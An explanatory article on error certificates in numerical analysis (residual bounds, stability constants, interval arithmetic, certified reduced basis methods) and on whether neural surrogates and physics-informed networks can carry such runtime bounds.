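# Can neural network behaviour carry runtime error certificates like those of numerical analysis?

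## What an error certificate is in numerical computing

Numerical analysis is the study of computing approximate answers to problems that have exact ones, such as systems of equations, integrals and differential equations. Its central quantity is the *error*, the distance between the computed answer and the true one. Measuring the error directly would require the true answer. For many problems, though, a program can bound the error by measuring how far the computed answer is from satisfying the equation that defines the true one, then combining that measurement with a proven constant. An *error certificate* is data supplied with a single output that lets anyone check a bound on that output's error.

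A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. Some networks are *surrogates*, fast approximate models that engineers use in place of a slow computation such as an airflow simulation. Others are *policies*, which map what a system observes, such as a robot's camera image, to the action it takes. Both compute their output in a single pass, and no step of that pass measures the error.

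Partial differential equations relate the rates of change of a quantity in space and time, and they underlie most physical simulation. Classical solvers for these equations check a tolerance on each solve, while learned surrogates have no stopping criterion and no check on the individual answer, as Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) describe in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*. This difference matters more as people become less involved in the process. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) mentions design loops that run thousands of simulations unattended, and engineers who ask language models to write the solver. Learned models are usually judged instead by their accuracy on test data not used in training. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, find that current practice goes no further,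 and they consider it insufficient because it does not show how the error responds to more data or a larger model. A good average over test inputs also does not bound the error on the input at hand.

Whether a network or a policy can carry a numerical error certificate while it runs depends on what such a certificate consists of. An example with two linear equations is enough to show its parts.

### From residual to error

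The system Ax = b, with a known matrix A, a known vector b and an unknown vector x, is a *governing equation*, a condition that defines the right answer and that a program can evaluate on any candidate answer. If a method produces a candidate x̂, its error is e = x − x̂, which we cannot compute without x. The *residual* is the amount by which the candidate fails to satisfy the governing equation. Here it is r = b − Ax̂, which takes one matrix-vector multiplication and one subtraction to compute.

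The two are related. Since b = Ax,

r = Ax − Ax̂ = Ae.

So the residual is the error after A has acted on it. Now let σ be the smallest singular value of A, which is the least factor by which A stretches any vector. If ‖v‖ denotes the length of a vector v, then ‖Av‖ ≥ σ‖v‖ for every v, and in particular ‖r‖ ≥ σ‖e‖. Provided σ is above zero, dividing gives

‖e‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / σ.

The error is at most the residual divided by σ. The number σ is the *stability constant* of the problem, the proven factor that limits how large an error a residual of given size can hide. (Many authors state the reciprocal and multiply by it. The content is the same, but a large constant is then the bad case, where here it is a small one.)

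The constant can matter more than the residual. Let

A = [[1, 1], [1, 1.0001]] and b = (2, 2.0001).

The true solution is (1, 1). The candidate (2, 0) satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by 0.0001, so its residual has length only 0.0001. But its error, the distance from (2, 0) to (1, 1), is about 1.41, as large as the solution itself. The two equations describe nearly parallel lines, so a point can move far along one while staying very close to the other. For the same reason, the smallest singular value is only about 0.00005, which gives an error bound of 0.0001 / 0.00005 = 2. The bound is correct, since 1.41 is below 2, and its size shows that the candidate may be worthless.

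A different candidate, (1.000035, 1.000035), has almost the same residual but an error of 0.00005. The two errors differ by a factor of about 28,000, so one cannot tell from the residual alone which candidate is more accurate. Lecture notes from the University of Arkansas state that, in general, the relative error lies between the relative residual divided by the condition number and the relative residual multiplied by it. In the Euclidean norm used here, the condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which is about 40,000 for this matrix.

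The effect also occurs in systems with more than two equations. The University of Colorado's *Example of an ill-conditioned linear system* gives five equations with simple fractions as coefficients, and a candidate solution that misses each equation by 0.00001. The candidate's third component is −12.4, but the true value is 2.52.

A small residual shows that the candidate exactly solves a nearby problem, but not that it is accurate. Here, (2, 0) is the exact solution for the right-hand side (2, 2). According to *Conditioning of linear systems* in Fundamentals of Numerical Computation, this is all one can expect of a linear solver. Sometimes it is enough. If b came from an instrument accurate to only three decimals, (2, 0) fits the measurements as well as (1, 1) does. But in that case the measurements do not determine x, and a small residual alone does not reveal this.

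### Bounds before and after the computation

The bound ‖r‖ / σ is an *a posteriori bound*, which a program computes from the output without using the true answer. An *a priori bound* is proved for a whole class of problems or inputs before any output exists.

The finite element method shows the difference. It divides a region into a mesh of small cells and approximates the solution of a differential equation by a polynomial on each cell. Chamoin and Legoll (2021), in *A pedagogical review on a posteriori error estimation in Finite Element computations*, derive the standard a priori bound, C · h^α · ‖u‖. Here h is the size of the largest cell, α depends on how smooth the true solution u is, and ‖u‖ measures the size of u and its derivatives. Halving h divides the bound by 2^α, which helps an engineer choose a method. But the engineer can't calculate the bound for a particular simulation, because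 u is unknown. Even when people can estimate the bound, Chamoin and Legoll note, it is usually much larger than the real error.

A priori bounds have a further weakness when applied to trained networks. The theorems behind them typically establish that an accurate network exists or describe the network that would minimise the training objective. Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025) argue in *Trustworthy AI in Numerics* that neither kind of theorem guarantees the accuracy of the network that training actually produced. They add that a general analysis of training is out of reach, because for some classes of optimisation problem with approximately given inputs, no algorithm can approximate a minimiser beyond a certain accuracy. It is unclear how much these impossibility results bear on a typical training run, but the first argument does not depend on them, since training may stop at a network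 that neither kind of theorem describes.

An a posteriori bound avoids this difficulty because the derivation above does not depend on how x̂ was produced. The inequality holds whether x̂ came from elimination, a neural network or a guess. This is the main reason to hope that certificates might transfer to networks.

### What every such certificate needs

The two-by-two example has three ingredients, and any certificate of this type needs all of them.

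1. **A governing equation.** Without a condition that defines the right answer, there is nothing for a candidate to fail. Linear systems and differential equations supply one; most of the behaviour that people want from networks does not.
2. **A computable residual.** For Ax = b this is cheap. For a differential equation the residual is a function over a whole region, and its values at sample points do not by themselves limit what it does in between.
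3. **A proven stability constant.** It belongs to the problem, not to the candidate, and somebody has to derive it or compute it with proof.

The constant need not come from a matrix. Take the Poisson equation −u″ = a on an interval of length L with prescribed values at both ends, which describes, for instance, the steady temperature along a heated rod. For this problem Hsiang and colleagues use the bound

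error ≤ (L²/8) · residual + mismatch at the ends,

where each quantity stands for its largest value anywhere on the interval. The factor is easy to confirm. A constant residual ε with no mismatch at the ends produces the error ε·x(L − x)/2, which peaks in the middle of the rod at εL²/8. On a rod of length 1, then, a residual of at most 0.01 everywhere and exact end values cap the error at 0.00125.

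The constant can be much larger for other equations. The Helmholtz equation, which describes waves, adds one term proportional to u to the Poisson equation. Near a resonant frequency, that term makes the constant enormous, so a modest residual can again accompany a very large error.

For linear systems, a proven σ is harder to obtain than it looks. LAPACK, a standard library of linear algebra routines, returns an error bound named FERR with the solution. In the worked example in Netlib's *Error Bounds for Linear Equation Solving*, FERR is 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ and the actual error is 4.3 × 10⁻⁷. The routine computes FERR from the residual but, as Netlib documents, estimates the matrix norm in the formula instead of proving a bound on it. FERR is therefore very good for everyday work but is not a proven bound, and Netlib warns that an approximate bound of this sort may fall below the true error.

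Rump (2010) surveys methods that do deliver proofs, and the one for linear systems is short. Take any square matrix R; in practice, R is an approximate inverse of A from ordinary arithmetic. Multiplying r = Ae by R gives Rr = RAe. If R is a decent inverse, then RA is close to the identity matrix I. Let c = ‖I − RA‖ measure how close. When c is below 1, RA leaves every vector with at least the fraction 1 − c of its length, and therefore

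‖e‖ ≤ ‖R(b − Ax̂)‖ / (1 − c).

This is again a residual divided by a stability constant, for the system multiplied by R. The program can compute everything on the right-hand side, and the theorem holds for every R with c below 1, so nobody has to trust the routine that produced R.

For the two-by-two system, the exact inverse is [[10001, −10000], [−10000, 10000]]. With this matrix as R, c is 0, and the bound on the largest component of the error of (2, 0) is 1, which equals the true error. If the entry 10001 is changed to 10000, c rises to 2, so the condition fails and nothing follows about the candidate. Rump stresses that most theorems of this kind are one-sided in the same way. If the program confirms the assumptions, the conclusion is true; otherwise there is no conclusion. The extra computing time is moderate. In Rump's timings, a refined version of the method took between 6.4 and 7.7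 times as long as plain elimination on systems of 100 to 2,000 unknowns.

### Rounding error and interval arithmetic

So far the arithmetic has been exact, and on a computer it is not. A standard double-precision number carries about 16 significant digits, and the processor rounds the result of each operation to fit. This *rounding error* is mostly harmless, but Rump gives a well-known case where it is not. With a = 77617 and b = 33096, the expression

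21b² − 2a² + 55b⁴ − 10a²b² + a/(2b)

evaluates to 1.1726… in single, double and extended precision. The true value is −0.8274…, so even the sign is wrong. The large terms should cancel to −2 and instead cancel to 0 in all three precisions, which means that repeating a computation with more digits and getting the same answer proves nothing either. Certificates are exposed to exactly this danger, because a residual is a difference between two nearly equal quantities, b and Ax̂.

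*Interval arithmetic* is the usual remedy. The program stores two numbers with the true value between them, instead of one rounded number. Every operation on such pairs yields a new pair that encloses every possible result. If π lies in [3.14, 3.15] and e in [2.71, 2.72], then π − e lies in [0.42, 0.44]. The processor rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so rounding can widen an interval but never exclude the true value, no matter how many steps the program runs.

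The weakness of interval arithmetic is that its intervals can become much wider than necessary. Adding e back to [0.42, 0.44], the interval for π − e, gives [3.13, 3.16], which is three times as wide as the original interval for π. This happens because the arithmetic treats the two occurrences of e as unrelated quantities, and the extra width accumulates over a calculation. Rump demonstrates this with Newton's method for √2, which finds about 16 correct digits in five steps in ordinary arithmetic. When each operation is replaced by its interval version and the starting interval is [1.4, 1.5], the enclosure after five steps is [−12.2, 8.5]. Interval elimination on random matrices failed in 96 per cent of Rump's trials with 60 unknowns and in all of them with 70, although such systems are usually not hard to solve.

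Rump concludes that people have used intervals in the wrong place. A rearranged Newton step, which applies intervals only to the correction and restarts each time from a midpoint, encloses √2 to 14 decimals in four steps from [1, 2]. In the linear case, ordinary fast arithmetic produces R and x̂, neither of which has to be proved accurate. Intervals are used only at the end, to bound ‖R(b − Ax̂)‖ and c from above. Nearly all the searching happens in the untrusted part of the computation, and the rigorous part is a short calculation on the original data. This division would be very convenient for a neural network.

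### Sound bounds and informative bounds

A method is *sound* if its stated guarantee always holds when its assumptions hold. A bound is *informative* if it is tight enough to support a decision. The interval [−12.2, 8.5] for √2 is sound but too wide to be informative. LAPACK's FERR is usually informative, but it is not sound.

Chamoin and Legoll measure both properties with the effectivity index, the estimated error divided by the true error. A sound bound has an index of at least 1, and an informative one has an index not far above 1. For the candidate (2, 0), the bound is 2 and the error is 1.41, so the index is 1.4. For the candidate (1.000035, 1.000035), the bound is also about 2, but the error is 0.00005, so the index is about 40,000. A user who relies on this certificate would reject a nearly perfect answer. Haugen and colleagues concede that their own certificates for networks are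 also sound but often pessimistic, and the user never learns by how much.

Iterative solvers routinely tighten a loose bound by continuing to reduce the residual. Since σ is fixed, reducing the residual to 10⁻¹⁰ lowers the bound to 0.000002, which is small enough for most purposes. A network that has made its single pass cannot tighten its bound this way unless another procedure improves its answer.

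Even good methods fail on extreme problems. Rump applies the theorem with R to a nine-by-nine system whose condition number is 4.7 × 10¹⁴ and whose true solution has every component equal to 1. The enclosures are roughly 0.84 to 1.16. For the ten-by-ten system of the same family, c is no longer below 1, so the method returns no enclosure.

### The right equation

An error certificate is sound only for the equation it covers. Rump gives an example using Emden's equation, −Δu = u², which models a heated metal band. He replaces the equation with a finite system of equations on a grid, computes a solution of that system, and rigorously encloses it within narrow bounds. The residual is about 4 × 10⁻¹² of the solution's size. But the solution is asymmetric, and a theorem guarantees that the solution of the original equation is symmetric. The certificate is correct for the grid system, but the solution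 it certifies is far from the solution of the differential equation.

A second gap lies between the differential equation and the physical world. Engineers have a pair of terms for the two concerns. *Verification* asks whether the computation solved the stated model correctly, and *validation* asks whether the model is the right one for its purpose. Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, are strict about the boundary: the real world plays no part in verification, while validation consists of comparison with experiment. Within verification, a further line separates the code from its individual answers. Engineers test a code on problems with known solutions, and *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* points out that success there says nothing about a particular output. An error certificate covers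 the particular output. (Rump's "verification methods" are rigorous error bounds in this sense. In machine learning, "neural network verification" usually means something else, a proof about a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs.)

Certificates therefore belong only to verification. This is also true for surrogates, including the reduced basis methods for which *Certified Reduced Basis Methods for Parametrized Partial Differential Equations* (Hesthaven, Rozza and Stamm, 2015) develops such bounds. Jakeman and colleagues discuss a network that predicts how fast the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland flows, given its thickness and the friction beneath it. The network was trained on output from a solver for the shallow-shelf approximation, a simplified set of equations for moving ice that require less computation. An error certificate for the network could at best bound the difference between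 its prediction and the solution of those equations. A residual cannot show whether the glacier follows the equations closely enough to forecast sea level. Checking that requires observations that were not used to train or calibrate the model. In this example, the model is calibrated with measured surface velocities, then validated by testing whether it predicts how fast the grounding line, where the ice lifts off its bed and begins to float, has moved in recent years.

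## Fast surrogates that bound their own error

Engineers often have to solve the same equation many times with different parameter values. For example, an inspector may estimate a crack's length from vibration measurements and need to know, on site, what load the part will still bear. Rozza, Huynh and Patera (2008), in *Reduced Basis Approximation and a Posteriori Error Estimation*, mention applications that need tens of thousands of solutions, far too many for an ordinary finite element solver. The *reduced basis method*, a surrogate for such cases, solves the full problem in advance at a few parameter values, builds every later answer from those solutions, and computes an error bound for each answer. This makes it the closest thing in numerical analysis to a learned component with an error certificate.

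### A plate made of two materials

Hesthaven and colleagues use heat conduction in a square plate as a running example. The plate has conductivity 1, and a disc of another material in the middle has conductivity μ, between 0.1 and 10. Heat enters at a constant rate along the bottom edge, the sides are insulated, and the top edge stays at temperature zero.

The finite element method turns the heat equation into a linear system A(μ)u = b, where u lists the temperatures at the grid points. Each material contributes its own part of the matrix:

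A(μ) = A₁ + μA₂.

A₁ comes from the plate around the disc and A₂ from the disc. Neither changes with μ.

The method first solves this system at N chosen values of μ and stores the solutions u₁, …, u_N, known as snapshots. For a new μ it looks for an approximate solution among their combinations,

û = c₁u₁ + … + c_N u_N.

This can work because the solution changes smoothly with μ. A temperature field may have thousands of entries, but the fields that arise as μ varies all lie close to a space of few dimensions. The program chooses the coefficients so that the residual r = b − A(μ)û has zero dot product with every snapshot. This step, called *Galerkin projection*, gives N equations for N unknowns. For heat conduction and similar problems, it also gives the combination of snapshots that minimizes the energy eᵀA(μ)e of the error e = u − û.

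### The bound on the temperature field

The certificate is again a residual divided by a stability constant, as for Ax = b, but it measures both error and residual differently. The size ‖v‖ of a temperature field v is defined by ‖v‖² = vᵀA(1)v, which is the squared temperature gradient added up over the plate. The residual r is measured by its *dual norm* ‖r‖∗, the largest value of rᵀv over all fields v of size 1, so rᵀe ≤ ‖r‖∗‖e‖.

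The stability constant is now the *coercivity constant* α, the largest number for which vᵀA(μ)v ≥ α‖v‖² holds for every v. In the two-material problem, vᵀA(μ)v is the squared gradient outside the disc plus μ times the squared gradient inside it. That sum is at least min(1, μ) times the total squared gradient, ‖v‖², so α is at least min(1, μ). This bound holds on every grid, however fine, which is the reason for measuring fields by their gradients.

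Since r = A(μ)e, the bound takes one line:

α‖e‖² ≤ eᵀA(μ)e = eᵀr ≤ ‖r‖∗‖e‖, and therefore ‖e‖ ≤ ‖r‖∗ / α.

At μ = 0.1, a residual norm of 0.001 gives an error bound of 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01. At μ = 1, the same residual would give a bound of 0.001. The bound is larger at μ = 0.1 because the disc conducts heat poorly, so an error in the temperature inside it disturbs the heat balance only a tenth as much as at μ = 1. A small residual can therefore correspond to a larger error.

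One can also limit how far the bound overestimates the error. The residual norm is at most max(1, μ) times the error, so at μ = 0.1 the true error is at least 0.001. The bound of 0.01 is therefore at most ten times too large, which the user knows in advance. For the two-by-two system of nearly parallel lines, the bound could be too large by a factor of 40,000. As with Ax = b, the bound holds however the candidate was produced, so a neural network could also predict the coefficients c.

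### The bound on a single output

Often the engineer wants one number, not a whole field. Suppose it is the temperature integrated along the bottom edge, s = bᵀu, which the surrogate approximates by ŝ = bᵀû. Because b = A(μ)u and A(μ) is symmetric,

s − ŝ = bᵀe = uᵀA(μ)e = ûᵀr + eᵀA(μ)e.

Galerkin projection makes the residual orthogonal to every combination of snapshots, including û, so ûᵀr is zero. That leaves only the energy of the error, which is never negative and is at most ‖r‖∗² / α. For μ = 0.1 and a residual norm of 0.001, the output is too low by at most 0.00001, while the field error could be as large as 0.01.

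The squaring depends on the projection and on the fact that the vector b describes both the heat source and the output. For other outputs, Rozza and colleagues solve a second, *dual* problem whose source is the output of interest, with its own reduced basis. The bound is then the product of the two residual norms divided by α. It still shrinks quickly as both bases grow, though it can be looser.

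### Offline and online stages

The certificate described so far would be too slow to compute, because finding ‖r‖∗ directly requires solving another system on the full grid, which the surrogate is meant to avoid. The solution is to divide the work into an *offline* stage, which runs once and may take hours, and an *online* stage, which runs for each new parameter value.

The division relies on the form of A(μ). Written out, the residual is

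r = b − Σ cₙA₁uₙ − μ Σ cₙA₂uₙ,

a combination of 2N + 1 vectors that do not depend on μ. Its squared dual norm is therefore a sum of products of the coefficients 1, −cₙ and −μcₙ, each product multiplied by a fixed number. With four snapshots there are nine vectors and 81 such numbers. The program computes them offline, and online it only has to look them up and add. The reduced system for the coefficients separates in the same way. The online cost does not depend on the size of the full grid at all, so one can afford a very fine grid offline.

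A problem with this structure has *affine* parameter dependence, meaning that its matrix is a sum of fixed matrices, each multiplied by a function of the parameters. A conductivity such as 1 + e^(−μx) is not affine, because the position x and the parameter μ do not separate. The *empirical interpolation method* approximates such a term with a sum of separable terms, but the certificate must then also cover the error of this approximation. According to Rozza and colleagues, the available estimators for this range from simple but less rigorous to completely rigorous but very cumbersome.

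Changes of shape can also make the sum long. One of their examples is an elastic cube with a block of another material inside. It has four parameters, three of which are the block's dimensions, and needs 48 matrices and four source vectors. With 22 snapshots, the residual combines 1,060 fixed vectors, and the table has about 1.1 million entries. Computing the error bound takes roughly 70 per cent of the online time.

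Hesthaven and colleagues test the two-material surrogate on 1,000 parameter values. The average bound on the square root of the error's energy falls from 0.36 with one snapshot to 0.0017 with two and 0.00000085 with four. With one to three snapshots, the bound is at most 2.4 times the error, within the theoretical limit of √10 (about 3.2) for this parameter range. With four, the worst ratio jumps to 20. Rounding is the likely cause, because the squared residual is by then so small that its terms must cancel to 12 digits or more. Here the bound came out too large, but rounding could also make one too small.

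### Choosing the snapshots with the bound

The parameter values for the snapshots still have to come from somewhere. The *greedy algorithm* uses the error bound to choose them:

1. Pick a large set of candidate parameter values and compute one snapshot.
2. Evaluate the surrogate and its error bound at every candidate.
3. Solve the full problem at the candidate with the largest bound, and add the solution to the basis.
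4. Repeat from step 2 until the largest bound is below the tolerance.

Only step 3 uses the full solver, once per snapshot. Rozza and colleagues apply the algorithm to a plate of nine blocks, eight of which have an adjustable conductivity between 0.1 and 10. The algorithm selects about 40 snapshots from 5,000 random candidates, which reduces the relative error of the output to 0.0001. The main alternative, *proper orthogonal decomposition*, compresses a large collection of solutions into a small basis, and would first need the full solution at all 5,000 candidates.

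Greedy selection optimizes only one step at a time, but Hesthaven and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees fast convergence under one condition. If the best possible N-dimensional spaces approximate all the solutions with an error that falls exponentially in N, at a fast enough rate, then the error of the greedy basis also falls exponentially. Some problems don't meet this condition because no small basis can approximate all their solutions well.

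In eight dimensions, 5,000 points are very few, since a regular grid of that size would have fewer than three values per parameter. But the program computes a new error bound for each set of parameter values the user enters. Where the training set was too thin, the bound is large but still holds.

The bound requires the surrogate to produce a field that one can insert into the equation. For a plate of two blocks with one parameter, Rozza and colleagues also tried fitting a simpler surrogate, a polynomial, directly to the output as a function of the conductivity. It was more accurate than the reduced basis and took less computation to evaluate. But it predicts only the output, so there is no residual to compute, and they found it difficult to obtain a rigorous and sharp bound on its error.

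### Bounding the stability constant

The formula min(1, μ) was easy to find because both materials contribute positive terms. In general, α(μ) is the smallest eigenvalue of a problem on the full grid. The online stage needs a proven lower bound on α(μ) without solving that problem, and the *successive constraint method* provides one.

For any field v, let y₁ and y₂ be the shares of its squared gradient outside and inside the disc. Then α(μ) is the smallest value of y₁ + μy₂ over all pairs (y₁, y₂) that some field can produce. The set of these pairs can be complicated, so the method replaces it with a larger set that has flat sides. In the larger set, each share must lie between its smallest and largest possible values, here 0 and 1. Each pair must also satisfy y₁ + μ′y₂ ≥ α(μ′) for a few stored values μ′, where the program has computed α(μ′) offline. Enlarging the set cannot raise the minimum,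 so the result is a lower bound on α(μ).

With μ′ = 1 and α(1) = 1, the second condition is y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1. The smallest value of y₁ + 0.1y₂ is 0.1, at the pair (0, 1), which again matches the formula. With more terms in the matrix, the calculation is a small *linear program*, a standard type of optimisation problem, whose size does not depend on the grid.

Another greedy search selects the stored values, adding a new μ′ wherever the gap between the lower bound and an upper bound is widest. Rozza and colleagues usually stop when the lower bound is at least a quarter of the upper one, because only a few more snapshots are needed to make up for a factor of four in the error bound. The nine-block plate needed 12 stored values, and a flow problem with three geometric parameters needed 63. Rozza and colleagues expect the number of stored values to grow exponentially with the number of parameters,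 except in problems like the plate where every term is positive.

This is not quite a proof by Rump's standards, because the inequality is exact but, in the flow problem, an iterative routine computes the stored eigenvalues to a relative accuracy of about 1 per cent. That error would hardly matter to an engineer, but a fully rigorous certificate would also need enclosures of those eigenvalues.

### How tight and how fast

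Rozza and colleagues compare the output bounds with the true errors for the nine-block plate. They report the largest bound over a test sample and the effectivity index.

| Snapshots | Largest output bound | Average effectivity | Largest effectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 31 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 7.6 | 37 |
| 30 | 0.015 | 12 | 62 |
| 40 | 0.0012 | 14 | 73 |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 10 | 58 |

With 40 snapshots, the bound is 0.0012, which would mean a true error of about 0.00008 if the effectivity were average. In theory, the effectivity can reach 100 for this problem, and the worst cases come fairly close. But ten extra snapshots reduce the bound by a factor of about 12, so making up for the looseness takes little more than a slightly larger basis.

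They measured speed on the elastic cube. The full model has 26,952 unknowns, and the surrogate with 22 snapshots reproduces its output to roughly the full model's own accuracy. Computing the output and its bound online is about 500 times faster than a full solve. The offline stage takes as much computation as 54 full solves, so the surrogate saves computation overall only after about 54 queries. They think the factor of 500 is probably too optimistic, since better finite elements and a better solver would speed up the full model. With a coarser full model of 6,315 unknowns, the factor was 50.

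### Where the certificates weaken

All these bounds apply to the distance from the fine-grid solution, which the literature calls the "truth", not from the solution of the differential equation. The output of the elastic cube's 26,952-unknown model is off by about 1 per cent, judging by a model four times as large. A reduced basis output with an error bound of 0.01 per cent would therefore still be off by about 1 per cent. Using a finer grid offline reduces this error without adding to the online computation, but someone has to check that the grid is fine enough.

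Wave problems are harder than heat problems. For the Helmholtz equation, vᵀA(μ)v can be zero or negative, so there is no coercivity constant. The bound uses the *inf-sup constant* instead, which is the smallest possible ratio of residual size to error size, like the smallest singular value σ for Ax = b. For the equation −u″ − k²u = f on a string of length π with fixed ends, using the same gradient-based measure of size, this constant is the smallest value of |1 − k²/n²| over n = 1, 2, 3, …. At k² = 0.5 it is 0.5, and a residual of 0.001 bounds the error by 0.002. At k² = 0.99, close to the first resonance, it is 0.01, and the bound for the same residual is 0.1. The solutions also change quickly with k there, so the basis has to be larger. Rozza and colleagues note that resonances often limit how many parameters one can include, or how wide their ranges can be.

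The worst case is a nonlinear problem that evolves in time. Burgers' equation, uₜ + u·uₓ = νuₓₓ, is a simple one-dimensional model of a fluid with velocity u and viscosity ν. An error in u at one moment feeds into the next. If errors can grow at a rate of up to L, a residual of constant size ρ allows an error of

ρ(e^(LT) − 1) / L

after time T, starting from an exact initial state. For Burgers' equation with fixed end values, and without the damping effect of viscosity, L is half the steepest downward slope of the computed solution. Take a slope of 10, so that L = 5, and ρ = 0.001. The bound is 0.002 at T = 0.5 and 4.4 at T = 2. The true error may be far smaller, because the bound assumes the fastest possible growth at every moment. Hesthaven and colleagues write that this exponential growth restricts the bounds for such problems to modest times and modest Reynolds numbers, meaning flows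 in which viscosity still matters a good deal.

### When the bound is too large

A certificate is only useful if the program can do something when the certificate fails. The response that takes the least computation is to use more of the stored snapshots. Rozza and colleagues show this for a crack growing from a hole, where the output is the energy that the material releases as the crack lengthens. They compute this energy by subtracting two outputs for slightly different crack lengths and dividing by 0.01, which multiplies both error bounds by 100. The resulting error bars are too wide to use with 15 snapshots but narrow with 30. The online program can switch from 15 to 30 itself because the larger basis contains the smaller one.

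If even the full basis is not enough, the program can run the fine-grid solver for that one parameter value. The solver is then the *fallback*, the trusted procedure used when a certificate fails. The program can also add the solver's solution to the basis as a new snapshot after extending the stored tables.

This arrangement keeps the accuracy of the full model but gives up some of the surrogate's speed. Suppose the surrogate is 500 times faster than the full solver and the program falls back on 1 per cent of queries. The average query then takes 0.002 + 0.01 = 0.012 of the time of a full solve, which is still 83 times faster. If the program falls back on 10 per cent of queries, the gain shrinks to just under tenfold. A loose bound therefore slows the program, because it triggers full solves even when the surrogate's answer was good enough. The arrangement also assumes there is time for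 a full solve. The inspector with the cracked part can perhaps wait, but a controller that must act within milliseconds needs a different kind of fallback.

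## Neural networks that solve known equations

The reduced basis method builds each answer from stored solutions. A neural network can represent a solution without them, and often without a mesh. Its output can still be substituted into the governing equation to obtain a residual. As in numerical analysis, a proven constant then converts a bound on the residual into a bound on the error.

A *physics-informed neural network* represents the solution of one problem. It takes a position x, and a time t if the problem has one, and returns the value û there. The network is a formula, so software can differentiate it exactly and insert the derivatives into the equation. For the heated rod, −u″ = a with prescribed end values, the residual at x is r(x) = a(x) + û″(x). Training adjusts the weights to reduce

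(1/n) Σ r(xᵢ)² + (mismatch at the ends)²

over n sample positions xᵢ, called *collocation points*. This needs no solved examples, but each new heat source a needs a new training run.

A *neural operator* avoids the retraining because, once trained, it handles each new problem in a single pass. It takes a whole function as input, such as the heat source, and outputs the corresponding solution. Training usually relies on many solved examples, sometimes with the residual as an additional objective. In the widely used *Fourier neural operator*, each layer splits its input into waves, multiplies the low-frequency ones by learned numbers, recombines them and applies a simple nonlinear function at every point.

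Both kinds of network can reach a very small training loss, but that alone does not prove a bound on the error. The loss is computed only at sampled points, and even a residual that is small everywhere bounds the error only when a stability estimate relates the two.

### A bound for the heated rod

The stability estimate for the heated rod, an error of at most (L²/8) · residual + mismatch at the ends, holds for any residual, not only a constant one. To see why, suppose that the residual is at most ε at every point of a rod of length L, and that û is off by at most δ at the ends. The error e = u − û then satisfies −e″ = r. Hsiang and colleagues compare it with the parabola φ(x) = x(L − x)/2, which is zero at both ends, satisfies −φ″ = 1 and peaks at L²/8. Consider

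w = δ + εφ − e.

At both ends w is at least zero. In between, −w″ = ε − r is never negative, so the graph of w never lies below the straight line joining its end values. Hence w is never negative, so e is at most δ + εφ. The same argument with +e shows that e is at least −(δ + εφ), and the estimate follows.

With L = 1, a residual of 0.08 and an end error of 0.01, the bound is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

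### Small at the samples, large in between

This argument fails if the residual is small only at the collocation points. For example, the residual r(x) = 16 sin²(100πx) on a rod of length 1 is zero at the collocation points 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1, so the training loss is also zero if the end values are right. But the residual averages 8 over the rod, and solving −e″ = r with e = 0 at both ends gives an error e of 1 in the middle.

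More points do not help if the function can also become steeper. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, construct functions that are zero at n + 1 evenly spaced points and rise to 1 between them, with slopes of 2ⁿ. For the trivial equation f = 0, the training error is zero for every n, while the maximum error stays at 1. They also prove that limiting the slopes of all candidate networks to a common bound restores convergence under some further conditions. Guarantees based on random points hold only with high probability. Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, note that samples alone may not be enough for a certified bound, because a network can represent a very narrow spike.

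A certificate for one particular network also needs a slope limit. Suppose the residual is at most 0.05 at sample points 0.01 apart, and its slope is at most 6 everywhere. No position is more than 0.005 from a sample point, so the residual is at most 0.05 + 6 · 0.005 = 0.08. This is the value in the rod example, so the error bound of 0.02 follows. The 0.05 can be measured at the sample points, but the slope limit of 6 has to be derived from the network's weights.

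### Why theorems about training are not enough

The a priori theorems about training do not cover the network that training actually returned, so they cannot replace a check on that network. Haugen and colleagues base their doubts about a general theory of training on much simpler optimisation problems, such as linear programming and the LASSO, which fits a linear model while penalising large coefficients. Some classes of these problems have a threshold ε₁. For any tolerance above ε₁, an algorithm can efficiently find an answer that close to a minimiser, but for tolerances below ε₁ no algorithm can. Below the threshold, even randomised algorithms cannot succeed with probability above one half. The obstacle arises when the algorithm receives its input as approximations, even arbitrarily precise ones, and floating-point arithmetic always works with approximations. These problems are all convex,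 which normally makes optimisation easy, whereas training a network is a non-convex problem.

Other theorems bound the error in terms of the training error, the number of samples and some constants. In *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks*, Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025) consider one such result theoretical rather than practical, because it is useful only once training has reached a low error, which is hard to ensure. With an a posteriori bound, poor training produces a large residual and a large bound.

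### Bounding the residual everywhere

Haugen and colleagues use the network's weights to limit the slope of the residual. They take a small square around each sample point, bound how much each neuron's input can vary within it, and carry these bounds through the layers to bound the first, second and third derivatives of the output. The residual of the heat equation contains second derivatives, so its slope involves third derivatives.

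They test this on u_t = κu_xx for x between −1 and 1 and times up to 1, with κ = 1/π² and initial temperature sin(πx). The network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons. For these values their stability estimate is

largest error at any time ≤ √2 · ‖residual‖ + ‖initial mismatch‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the integrated square, not the largest value. With 50 million squares, their figures limit the residual term to 0.0064. With 3.2 billion, which took about ten hours on one graphics processor (GPU), the limit drops to 0.0053. Their best estimate of the term itself is 0.0052, so a finer grid would gain almost nothing.

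The other term, the squared initial mismatch, has a published value of 1.03, roughly the squared size of the initial temperature itself. This makes the complete bound about 1, which is too large to be useful. Either the network starts from the wrong temperature or the table contains a mistake.

Haugen and colleagues' accept-or-reject test keeps halving the squares until the bound falls below a chosen tolerance. If the test stops, the network is accurate to that tolerance. The test may run forever on an accurate network, because the bound can stay above the tolerance even when the error is below it. They therefore run it on a sequence of networks, and prove that it eventually accepts one if the sequence includes networks whose values and first and second derivatives are arbitrarily close to those of the true solution.

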